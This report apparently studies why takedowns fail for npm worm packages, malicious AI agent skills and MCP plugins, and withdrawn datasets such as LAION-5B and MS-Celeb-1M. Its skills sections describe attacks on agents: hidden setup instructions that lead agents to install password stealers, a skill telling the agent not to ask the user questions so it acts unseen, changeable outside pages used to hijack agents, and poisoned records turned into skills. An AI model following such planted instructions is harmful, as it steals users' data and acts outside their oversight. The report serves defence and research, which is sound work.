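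On September 7, four npm packages contained a malicious file identical to the one from the May wave. Security companies had published its hash months earlier, and in July npm had introduced a scan that holds every new upload for five to 15 minutes before anyone can install it. The security company Corgea (2026) found that the four packages went online at 09:25 UTC and that npm replaced them with placeholders at 13:50, almost four and a half hours later.

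The other waves mostly used new versions of the worm, so they are better described as new attacks than as failures to remove an old file. The September case was a re-upload of an old file, which a comparison with a list of known hashes would have caught. It is unclear why npm's scan did not catch it.

### After npm has removed the package

Unit 42 found that after a programmer installs an infected package, ChainDrop leaves files in the project folder. These restart the worm when the programmer opens the project in a common code editor. The worm was also designed to restart whenever someone used Claude Code in the folder, but this did not work in the version Unit 42 examined. A colleague who copies the folder and opens it may become infected by the copied files without installing anything from npm.

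Victims can also reinfect their own systems. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by the security company Sygnia in which firms had published infected packages and also used them internally. When such a firm rebuilt a system and restored its own software, it risked reinstalling the worm. Sygnia advises firms to rebuild from sources they know are clean.

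Victims also need to cancel stolen tokens, but doing so may be dangerous. Likhith warns that ChainDrop installs a program that launches another attack when the owner cancels a stolen GitHub token, and says victims should remove the program first. Unit 42 found the installer for this program in its sample but nothing that activated it. Removing the program first is still sensible, because it takes little effort and other versions of the worm may behave differently.

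Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, quotes a security specialist who recommends that companies treat any installation as a possible credential theft, even if they never used the package. By October, Trent (2026) was describing such attacks as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

### Illustration: when a worm grows

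Each maintainer whose account the worm takes over counts as one infection. The worm grows if each infection causes more than one other before someone stops it. At an invented rate of 0.2 new infections per hour, each infection causes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 others if npm removes the infected packages after four hours, and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 if npm takes six hours.

The two outcomes look similar at first but soon diverge. Starting from 100 infections, a worm with a value of 0.8 produces 80 more, then 64, then 51, and dies out after about 500 in total. With a value of 1.2, the tenth round alone has about 620 infections, and the worm keeps growing until it runs out of victims or someone intervenes. At 0.2 new infections per hour, the value stays below 1 only if the response takes less than five hours, and npm's response on September 7 would have been just quick enough.

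The hourly rate varies widely, though. The infected version of keyv was npm's latest for only about an hour and 40 minutes, but the worm still spread. People and build systems download keyv roughly 900,000 times an hour. The worm could also have spread faster after it went from 20 packages per victim to 100. If that raised the rate fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, npm would have had one hour instead of five.

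The calculation is a good argument for fast takedowns, even if they miss some copies. But it assumes that removal stops an infection completely. If a stolen token still works, or a mirror still serves an infected version, the worm can keep spreading after npm removes the infected packages.

### The case against hard deletion

Registries could leave fewer surviving copies by destroying files whenever someone deletes a package. Many programmers oppose this because other people's software may depend on those files. In 2016 the developer of left-pad, a tiny npm package, removed it, and many projects that relied on it stopped building. npm restricted unpublishing as a result. The removal of atomicwrites from PyPI started a similar debate, which had not led to a policy change by March 2026, according to CERT.at.

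In *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a programmer describes the same problem with jaxlib, a machine learning package. The programmer's company had specified exact versions of all its dependencies, but its project still failed to build whenever Google deleted the jaxlib version it needed. The programmer later helped fund a startup that has archived every package deleted from PyPI since September 2023 and offers the files for download.

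Other participants pointed out that such an archive would contain a lot of malware. The programmer argued that authors should not have full control over a package once it is public, since they cannot know whose software they will break by deleting it. Another participant asked in response what would happen if a company accidentally published its secrets and noticed within five minutes, but an efficient mirror had already copied them.

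One problem is that PyPI did not record why packages were deleted. A mirror meant to keep old software working therefore cannot distinguish a useful version of jaxlib from a program that steals passwords, so it either keeps both or deletes both. Advisory databases, which list known malicious packages, can help. The startup began using one to put warnings on its pages. It can also see which of its users install a listed package and warn them, which would be a form of revocation.

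The objections to deletion mostly concern useful software, and nobody's work depends on a package that exists only to steal passwords. CERT.at takes no firm position on deletion in general, but argues that malicious files should no longer be available through the channels that delivered them. Researchers could get them elsewhere, with some protection against running them by accident.

Researchers do need copies of deleted packages. Guo and colleagues used mirrors to get packages that PyPI had already removed. Corgea notes that once npm has put up a placeholder, companies often have to search their own caches and logs to find out whether they installed the malicious version.

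When Gu and colleagues studied Maven Central, the main registry for Java, it kept malicious packages in storage but did not let the public download them. Two mirrors each continued to serve more than 200 of these blocked packages because they had not copied the change in status.

An infected release of a useful package needs slightly different treatment, because people still want the package. With keyv, npm withdrew the malicious version and made the previous one the latest again, so new users got working software. A project whose lock file named the malicious version might fail to build, but that is better than installing the malicious code.

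## Agent skills and plugins after removal

When npm withdrew the infected version of keyv, people who installed keyv by name got the previous version, because their installers check npm for which version to fetch. Many agent skills are not checked against a central source, because developers copy them between repositories and the agent reads only the copy.

### Why a skill is hard to recall

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of this copying. Seddik reconstructed how skills spread through public GitHub repositories in the format's first ten months, using the dataset described in *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), in which 50.5% of the skill files are byte-for-byte copies of another file. He used the repositories' histories to date 2.19 million "adoptions", or cases in which a repository acquired a skill.

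Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. Seddik also grouped the repositories that held exactly the same version of a skill in a given week. When any repository in a group changed the skill, every repository in the group moved to the same new version in 11.1% of cases. This happened much more often when the repositories had a single owner, and almost never when they belonged to different people.

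The 11.1% figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on knowing who copied from whom. Seddik's method often attributes a copy to a large catalogue of skills when it came from somewhere else. Where an installer had recorded the true source, the method identified it in only 26.7% of cases.

For comparison, Seddik cites a study in which copied code files received security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. This comparison slightly disadvantages skills, because a security fix gives people a better reason to update than an ordinary edit does. But a takedown is probably even easier to miss than an edit, because there is no new version to adopt.

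Anyone who wants to recall a skill would also have to reach many other authors. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills and found at least one near-copy for 66.8% of them. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Starting from 938 skills with security-relevant code, the study found 6,376 related skills, of which 2,676 contained the same kind of code. Legitimate skills can also contain such code, so these 2,676 are candidates for inspection, not confirmed malware.

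### The skills.sh campaign of July 2026

The best-documented takedown of malicious skills involved the campaign mentioned at the start of the report. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a timeline of it. The attacker imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use, and spread programs that stole passwords and keys through Python packages on PyPI and skills listed on skills.sh.

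| Date in 2026 | Packages on PyPI | Skills on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | | The attacker copies Paperclip's public repository, including its skills, to a lookalike account |
| July 5 | | The directory first shows installations; the skills are still clean |
| July 11 | | The attacker adds harmful setup instructions; the skills appear on the trending list the same day |
| July 13 | The first package appears, and researchers catch it in under two hours | |
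| July 20 | The second package appears, and researchers catch it within the hour | |
| July 26 | Last recorded downloads of both packages | |
| July 30 | | The attacker adds another way to start the malicious program |
| August 1–2 | | Zenity Labs finds the skills; the hosts remove them within 12 hours of its report |

The harmful skills were public for about 22 days. Researchers found each package in less than two hours. Kamil Mankowski, who ran the lock-file experiment for CERT.at, helped report both. But downloads of the first package continued for 13 days after its discovery. Some of these downloads may have come from researchers and mirroring tools.

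The skills were harder to recognise as malicious because their main files described ordinary tasks. The harmful instructions were in a separate setup document, which the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills contained no harmful instructions but sent the agent to another skill that led to this document. The skills had also gained installations while they were clean, so they already looked popular when the attacker changed them.

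The directory's total of more than 1.7 million covers the whole group of skills up to August 2. It counts installations rather than people and includes those from the clean period, which probably make up a small part of it. On July 11 the 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installations across six skills. If the previous days were no busier, the clean period contributed less than a fifth of the total.

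A bigger problem is that the total may count the same user several times. Individual skills in the group each showed close to 300,000 installations. If people usually installed the group together, the total represents about 300,000 installations of the group, and one person or automated system could still be behind many of those. An installation did no harm until something triggered the malicious program. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attacker robbed.

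The takedown by GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, stopped new installations and closed one of the two routes to the malicious code that the setup document gave agents. That route was to install Paperclip from the attacker's GitHub repository, and it failed for every copy of the skills once GitHub had deleted the repository. The other route led to the attacker's server, which neither company controlled. Zenity Labs advised defenders to block the server and search their network records for contact with it.

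Zenity Labs writes that copied instructions "may remain" in other repositories, on sites that collect skills, and on users' machines. Li and colleagues state that copies did remain in all three, but their only source is Zenity Labs. Copies on users' machines very probably survived, since the takedown could not delete them. It is unknown whether anyone had copied the harmful version to another repository or site.

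Li and colleagues also describe an identical file in seven separate locations, so that removing one would leave the other six reachable. According to Zenity Labs, the seven locations were folders in a single repository, and GitHub removed them all when it deleted that repository. The attacker had duplicated the file so that several skills could use it.

Li and colleagues offer only this campaign as a real case of what they call "post-takedown replication", in which copies of a skill survive its removal. The mechanism is clear enough, but nobody has counted how many copies of a malicious skill remain after the original is removed. Seddik found that skills with risky capabilities spread to fewer repositories than chance would predict, so the spread of ordinary skills may poorly predict how far malicious ones spread.

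### Removal and return on ClawHub

ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, had its first large wave of malicious skills in early 2026. Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills included instructions to install a "prerequisite" before use, which was a program that stole passwords and other data. Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal.

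By February 16 Koi's count had risen to 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share Koi had found to be malicious fell from about 12% to just under 8%. The counts appear to be running totals, so they do not show how many malicious skills a user could install on either date, or how many of the new ones were copies of removed ones. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers had already counted at least 1,184 malicious skills by February 5 and traced them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

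*Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by the security company Snyk, describes how quickly a removed skill could return. A skill called "clawhub" posed as the ClawHub registry's official tool for managing skills. It had 7,743 downloads when Snyk identified it on February 2. ClawHub removed it on February 3. Later that day, a Snyk engineer found that the attacker had published a variant under a slightly different name. The variant had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk issued its warning on February 4.

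The new listing had far fewer installations than the old one had downloads, so removal set the attacker back. But republishing took very little effort, because the skill was only a page of instructions and the malicious programs were on other websites.

In *Technical Report*, another study from Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical collection from ClawHub. Eight could still be installed when the study came out on February 5. Four of the eight share names with skills on the list Koi had published and given to ClawHub. Either ClawHub had not yet removed them or somebody had put them back under the same names.

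ClawHub then began to scan skills automatically, using the malware service VirusTotal and its own tool, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. One of them contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to examine. JFrog had publicly described this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

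Two of the five were new attacks that used almost the same false prerequisite as the February campaign, but with a new server and a different data-stealing program. A server from the February campaign was also still active more than three months after researchers first disclosed it, so a skill installed in February and forgotten might still have been able to fetch malware in May.

Deleting a skill did not always clean the machine. Unit 42 describes early skills that posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled task on the user's computer. The task kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill, and checking the agent's list of skills would not have revealed it.

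Li and colleagues warn of a less visible version of the same problem, in which a skill with permission to write files can add its own text to the standing instructions that many agents read at the start of every session. The agent can't tell these additions from instructions its user wrote, and will keep following them after the skill is removed. Cleaning up after a malicious skill therefore includes reading the instruction files, and Li and colleagues suggest that software could also watch them for unexpected changes.

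Koi offers a partial form of revocation. Its tool, Clawdex, checks the skills on a user's machine, including those installed before Koi knew about them, against Koi's database of malicious skills. This helps only people who have installed Clawdex, which probably excludes anyone who hasn't heard about the malicious skills.

### How far takedowns succeeded

Registries do act when researchers give them good evidence. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They ran the 4,287 that had suspicious features in isolated environments with fake passwords and keys, to see whether the skills would steal them. Two researchers then reviewed the skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

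When Liu and colleagues submitted their study, 147 of the 157 malicious skills were gone. The published version reports that all 157 are "removed or deindexed". This is a very good response to disclosure, although users had already been exposed to such skills for about three months.

However, the two registries mainly list skills in public GitHub repositories, and deindexing a skill leaves its repository in place. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the 157 skills were only deindexed, and they did not look for other copies or for machines that still had the skills. Their result supports the claim that the listings are gone, which is the weakest of the seven claims about resolving an incident.

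A registry would need reliable scanners to find malicious skills without waiting for researchers. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three scanners on the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had examined. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%). Human reviewers estimated that the best scanner caught about 61% of the skills it should have flagged, and the worst about 22%.

With error rates like these, deleting every skill that any scanner flags would probably remove many useful ones, while deleting only those that all three flag would miss many harmful ones. User feedback cannot easily make up for these errors, because 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments. Disclosed skills are easier to handle than unknown ones, because once researchers have confirmed that a file is malicious, a registry can at least look for exact copies without judging the file again.

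### One invented name in 237 repositories

Copies can spread just as widely when nobody intends any harm. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced a mistake to October 17, 2025, when a developer added 47 skills written by a language model to a public repository. At least two contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

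By January 2026 the invented name was in 237 repositories. Around 100 were forks that had kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories. Someone had translated the skill into Japanese, and someone else had changed the command to use a different installer but kept the false name. None of these people seem to have checked whether the package existed.

On January 14 Eriksen registered the name on npm and published an empty package under it. The package was downloaded about 74 times that day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and security scanners fetch everything. Downloads of an unused package then usually fall to zero, but these continued at one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills' instructions. That is plausible, though a few daily downloads over less than a week can't prove it.

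No one was harmed, and few agents were involved. But an attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on the agents' machines. Correcting the skill in the original repository would not have prevented this, because the other 236 repositories would still have contained the false name.

Eriksen made all 237 copies safe with a single registration, without contacting any of their owners, because every copy, including the Japanese one, contained an instruction for agents to fetch the same package from the same registry. In the skills.sh campaign, one of the two routes in every copy similarly depended on the attacker's GitHub repository, so deleting the repository disabled that route in all of them.

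Attackers can also exploit such dependence. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which a company called Air Security published a skill that contained no harmful content but directed agents to a web page the company controlled. The skill passed review and every security scanner the company tried. After people had installed it, the company changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The company also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 relied on outside instructions that someone could change in this way.

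If a harmful skill needs an outside page, package or server, shutting that down can disable every copy, but this doesn't work on a skill that contains all its own instructions. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found forbids the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions, which lets it act without the user's knowledge. That instruction will work in any copy, even if every website connected with the skill is gone.

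It would be better to catch such skills before they spread. Seddik found that almost all copies come from a small number of repositories. Using only data from before April 2026, Seddik ranked repositories by how likely others were to copy from them. Reviewing the top 100 and removing their risky skills would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars.

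Reviewers would have some time to do this, because a new skill usually takes weeks to reach most of the repositories that will eventually adopt it. But even choosing the best 100 repositories with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the risky adoptions. Roughly half involved skills created after the review.

### Skills that an agent writes itself

Some agents write their own skills by using a language model to turn records of past tasks into reusable instructions. If someone has planted a harmful example in the records, the agent may write a harmful skill from it. The agent stores the skill separately from the records.

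In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the owner of such an agent finds and deletes the harmful records. They gave an agent system 65 task records that contained harmful actions under innocent descriptions, such as sending private data to an outsider as a "backup". The system turned these records into 264 skills. A language model acting as a safety checker flagged 98.5% of the original records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the resulting skills.

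The researchers then ran 25 tasks designed to trigger the harmful behaviour. It occurred in 68% of the tasks when the agent was given the harmful records directly, in 40% when only the skills were available, and still in 32% after the researchers deleted the records.

The attacks succeeded on ten tasks before the deletion and eight after it, which Ying and colleagues report as 80% of the attacks surviving. With so few tasks, the difference may be due to chance. The deletion did not touch the separate library that held the skills, and a language model selected which skill to use, so its selections could have varied between runs. The experiment does show that deleting the records left most of the problem in place.

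The tests are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. The researchers counted a task as triggered if the agent selected a skill that their automatic checks judged harmful. The agent did not carry out the actions on any real service. All the tests used one language model. In a larger test of how the agent selects skills, 305 of the 356 skills in the library were poisoned, which is far more than any real user is likely to have.

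Still, an owner who finds a poisoned record needs to know which skills the agent made from it. Ying and colleagues recommend linking every skill to the records behind it, so that deleting a record prompts a review of the skills derived from it. Without those links, the owner would have to inspect the whole library using checks that missed most of the harmful skills in this experiment.

### postmark-mcp, a plugin that kept copying emails

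Plugins that run on the user's machine survive removal in much the same way. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server is a plugin that connects an AI assistant to a tool or service through a common standard. In 2025 a developer published one on npm called postmark-mcp, which let assistants send emails through Postmark, a commercial email service. The developer had taken the code from a genuine Postmark project of the same name, but Postmark had no connection with the npm package.

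The first fifteen versions of the postmark-mcp package worked as expected. According to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found Stealing Emails in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The emails still reached their recipients, so neither the assistant nor its user had any reason to notice. People who stayed on an earlier version were not affected.

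Koi discovered the change and wrote to the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations from npm, but the assistants of people who already had the package kept sending copies of their emails to the developer. A Koi researcher made the same point to Infosecurity Magazine, in *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, while the copying continued.

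Koi describes its estimate of the damage as guesswork. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, and arrived at 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received between 3,000 and 15,000 a day.

Koi's weekly download figure also looks doubtful. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the removal, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. Some of those downloads would have come from mirrors and scanners, as with react-codeshift. The number of affected organisations could be well below 300, but nobody has published a count of victims.

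Users had to do the remaining work themselves. Snyk's September 26 advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), told anyone who had used the package since mid-September to assume they were exposed. It advised them to uninstall the package, change any password or key they had ever sent through it, and search their email logs for copies sent to the developer's domain. Uninstalling stops the copying, but the developer keeps the emails already received, including any passwords in them.

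Such an advisory reaches people who read it or whose security software checks installed packages against it. Postmark was better placed to reach the others. According to The Stack, Postmark publicly disowned the package and encouraged affected users to check their logs. Because the package sent its emails through Postmark's service, Postmark could probably also have searched for messages with the hidden recipient, warned the customers who had sent them, and stopped delivering copies to that address.

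## Withdrawn datasets and their derivatives

A copied dataset rarely leaves traces like those postmark-mcp left in Postmark's email system. It sits on a researcher's disk and sends no data to anyone, and a model trained on it works without it.

### Files and links

Some datasets contain the photographs, recordings or texts themselves. When the host withdraws one of these, new users can't get it from that host, but people who already downloaded it still have the full contents.

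Other datasets are only lists of links. Each row of an image list gives a picture's web address and a caption, and a program downloads the pictures when someone wants to train a model. Withdrawing the list does not remove the pictures from their websites or delete existing copies of the list. If a website deletes a picture, the link stops working in every copy of the list, including copies nobody knows about. Neither step removes pictures that people have already downloaded.

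Two people who use the same list of web pages at different times may also get different data. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024) describes this problem in datasets used to train summarisation software, and notes that snapshots of the pages can reduce it. Snapshots make research easier to repeat, but they preserve pages that their original websites have deleted.

### DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M

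*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) is the founding study of what happens to withdrawn datasets. It lists 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and examines three in detail: Labeled Faces in the Wild, the most cited of the 54, and DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the most cited of those that their creators had withdrawn.

DukeMTMC contained videos of people on Duke University's campus, recorded in ways that broke the university's research ethics rules. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of photographs from the web of people it classed as celebrities, but some were private individuals who had not agreed to take part. Both went offline in 2019 after public criticism.

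Peng and colleagues listed the known derivatives of each dataset and collected the papers that cited the dataset or a derivative. They then read a sample of 946 papers to see which had used the data. For the two withdrawn datasets, the sample covered about a fifth of the citing papers.

| What Peng and colleagues found | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | No remaining source | Still available from two sites |
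| Derived datasets still available with original images | 2 | 5 |
| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on it | 0 | 20 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |

Scaling this up to all the citing papers suggests about 370 uses of DukeMTMC data and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M data in 2020. The true numbers may be higher, since the researchers kept finding derivatives missing from their list. But some of the papers probably describe experiments already finished when the datasets were withdrawn.

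Most of this use was through derivatives. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* (2020), the same researchers found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown. At least 116 of them (86%) used a derived dataset.

The most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of individual people cropped from the Duke recordings, for testing whether a program recognises the same person on different cameras. Researchers used it much more often than the original. They did not need to visit Duke's page, so many may not have noticed when the page disappeared.

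MS-Celeb-1M contained many errors, and five of its derivatives were cleaned-up versions, so researchers had good technical reasons to prefer them to the original.

Trained models also extended the data's reach. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on it offered them under licences that permit commercial use, so a company could benefit from the photographs without downloading them.

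### Why a silent takedown persuades few people

Peng and colleagues say that withdrawing a dataset can reduce harm in two ways, by making the data hard to get or by telling people that they ought not to use it. The second could still work when copies are widespread, but only if someone explains why the data should not be used.

Neither dataset's own page explained why it had been withdrawn. Microsoft's page for MS-Celeb-1M contained only filler text, and Duke's page for DukeMTMC stopped loading. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologised in the university's student newspaper, where a computer scientist in another country was unlikely to see it.

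A researcher who found either page missing could easily have assumed that the link was broken or a grant had ended. A reviewer who objected to the data would have had no official statement to cite. The takedown of MS-Celeb-1M also removed the official copy of its licence, which prohibited people from redistributing the dataset or its derivatives.

An explicit statement alone does not solve the problem. When researchers showed in 2020 that Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures, contained slurs and offensive labels, its creators published a letter explaining the withdrawal and asking people to delete their copies. A popular directory then put a warning on its page for the dataset: "This dataset has been retracted and should not be used" (*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, 2024). Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) report in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*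 that people nevertheless continued to share and use the dataset. Neither they nor Peng and colleagues compared how far use fell after explicit and silent withdrawals. Silence probably makes a withdrawal less effective, but these studies don't show by how much.

### A standard way to withdraw a dataset

Luccioni and colleagues presented their framework at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They examined six datasets that had been withdrawn or cut down by their creators. Only the creators of Tiny Images had publicly told people to stop using the data. Another of the six, a collection of YouTube videos of transgender people, was only a list of links, as its lead researcher said when a journalist asked about the lack of consent.

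The framework has three elements. The dataset's creator writes a deprecation report (deprecation is formal withdrawal from use). The dataset has a permanent identifier, which can lead to the report after the data are gone. A large conference or professional body keeps a central register of withdrawn datasets, so researchers need to check only one place.

For example, suppose a laboratory decides to withdraw FaceFeels, a fictional set of six million face photographs for training emotion detectors. Its report gives the reasons and sets a withdrawal date 30 days away. The laboratory emails everyone who downloaded the dataset and asks a repository that has a copy to delete it and post a notice. Users have 30 days to appeal. The laboratory keeps one copy under restricted access for researchers who want to audit systems trained on the data. It asks all other researchers to stop using the data,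 and conferences can require authors to confirm that they have stopped.

The emails are the only part of this plan sent directly to holders, and the laboratory can send them only because it asked for an address before each download. DukeMTMC's creators had asked downloaders for nothing. A creator who might later want to revoke a dataset has to prepare before publishing it. Even then, the email will miss anyone who got the data from a colleague or through a derivative.

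The conference check has a similar gap, as Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge, because a company can train a product on a withdrawn dataset without publishing a paper about it. Thirty days' notice may be fair when users need to rearrange their research, but it would be indefensible for a dataset that contains illegal images. The framework allows for this by letting the schedule depend on the harm.

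The locked copy addresses an objection to withdrawal that Peng and colleagues take from the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen. People need to be able to study a dataset that has shaped systems in everyday use, and they can't if every copy is gone.

Adoption of permanent identifiers and standard withdrawal procedures for datasets has been slow. Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found permanent identifiers on only about 3% of computer vision datasets. More than two years later, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* still found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset.

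### LAION-5B: finding the links

LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI research. Its largest, LAION-5B, listed about 5.85 billion image links with their captions, which LAION extracted from a public archive of web pages. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that LAION's list included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had compared the pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images and used other tools to find further candidates. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION had distributed only links, but the study concluded that anyone who had downloaded the pictures, even in late 2023, possessed "thousands of illegal images" (quoted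 in 404 Media).

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, along with the older LAION-400M and every derivative it knew of and could reach. It asked everyone else to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from journalists only a day before the report came out. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers had reported the pictures' addresses to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the pictures were being removed from the websites. Their removal would also disable the links in old copies of the dataset.

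LAION then had to find the illegal links without opening them. It could do this because it had computed cryptographic hashes of the images in early 2023 to protect users against a different problem.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described how datasets distributed as lists of links can be poisoned. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, somebody else can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will train on the new picture, although the list hasn't changed. If a hash of each original picture is stored, a downloader can reject any file that doesn't match.

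The defence protects only people who run the check. The check also rejects pictures that have changed for innocent reasons, such as a website compressing them again, so the usable dataset shrinks over the years. It would miss any swap made before LAION computed the hashes. And because a matching hash shows only that a picture is the same as in early 2023, the abuse images would have passed as well.

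In 2024 the same hashes proved useful for finding those images, because LAION could compare them with child protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images.

| Date in 2024 | Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 22 | Internet Watch Foundation, UK | 1.5 million | 11 |
| March 20 | Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
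| March 26 | Internet Watch Foundation, longer list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| April 24 | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The three sources' final counts sum to 2,861, but LAION reports 2,236 matches in total and does not explain the difference of 625. The most likely reason is that some links matched more than one list. Thiel had worked with the Canadian Centre, so their lists probably overlapped. If no link matched more than two lists, 625 links matched exactly two.

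LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But this bound covers only images that LAION's partners knew about by July 2024, and the list may have contained links to abuse images that no organisation had yet identified. A cryptographic hash would also miss a known image that somebody had resized.

### Cleaning an old copy

On August 30, 2024, LAION published the cleaned list as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It removed the 2,236 links to abuse images together with millions of others, because telling holders of the old list which 2,236 to delete would have given everyone a directory of those images.

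LAION removed the links that matched illegal images along with millions of others. Someone who holds the old list can compare it with the new one and delete the missing links, and the pictures downloaded from them, without learning which links were illegal. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million links that automatic filters had marked as probably unsafe, so about one removed link in 29,000 was a match. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million, or one match in 79,000.

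This method also works on derivatives that still contain the web addresses. If someone has kept only the pictures, there is nothing to compare. The holder also has to know that the derivative came from LAION-5B, which may not be obvious after several people have renamed and merged it.

The clearest documented case of such a cleaning is in *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, May 2026), which describes an open dataset of 103.8 million images built partly from the English section of LAION-5B. The dataset keeps only those LAION images whose links also appear in the stricter version of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million images.

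Aubin and colleagues also used COYO, a second list of links made from the same kind of web archive. The comparison applied only to the LAION images, so a link it removed could in principle have come back through COYO. They ran three further filters for sexual or unsafe images on the whole collection, which makes this less likely.

Other researchers started with the cleaned list. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it because the original was no longer available, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) made a new derivative from it. In both cases, the takedown steered new users to a safer version, as LAION intended. These cases provide little evidence about people who already had the old one.

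*SafeVision* (2025) describes a tool that detects unsafe images and uses training images from LAION-400M, the older dataset that LAION withdrew in December 2023. The paper cites the dataset's original 2021 release, but this doesn't establish whether the copy used had been cleaned.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, another huge list of links, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both come from the same web archive. LAION's takedown did not affect CommonPool, so people who hold copies of it would have to make their own comparison. LAION can tell who has the clean version, Re-LAION-5B, because it requires people who download it to give their affiliation, but it has not published a count of those who still have the old version or have cleaned it.

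ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) reports that Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn next, since cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on the old version.

### NudeNet

NudeNet was a dataset of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers used it to train software that detects nudity. Unlike LAION-5B, it contained the pictures themselves, so everyone who downloaded it received whatever was in it.

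404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended a mobile app developer's accounts after he uploaded the dataset to his Google storage. Google had apparently recognised the abuse images in his private copy, while the public copy remained available. The developer told a child safety organisation, which eventually led to the dataset's removal.

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 pictures that the Centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. These are minimum figures, because the Centre did not look for abuse images that were new to it.

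The dataset had been available for more than six years, since June 2019, on a file-sharing site for researchers. After the Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images disappeared from the site.

The Centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 (26%) had used the dataset itself and 29 (58%) had used the classifier. The Centre calls this review non-exhaustive and does not describe how it chose the 50, so the percentages may not hold for the other works.

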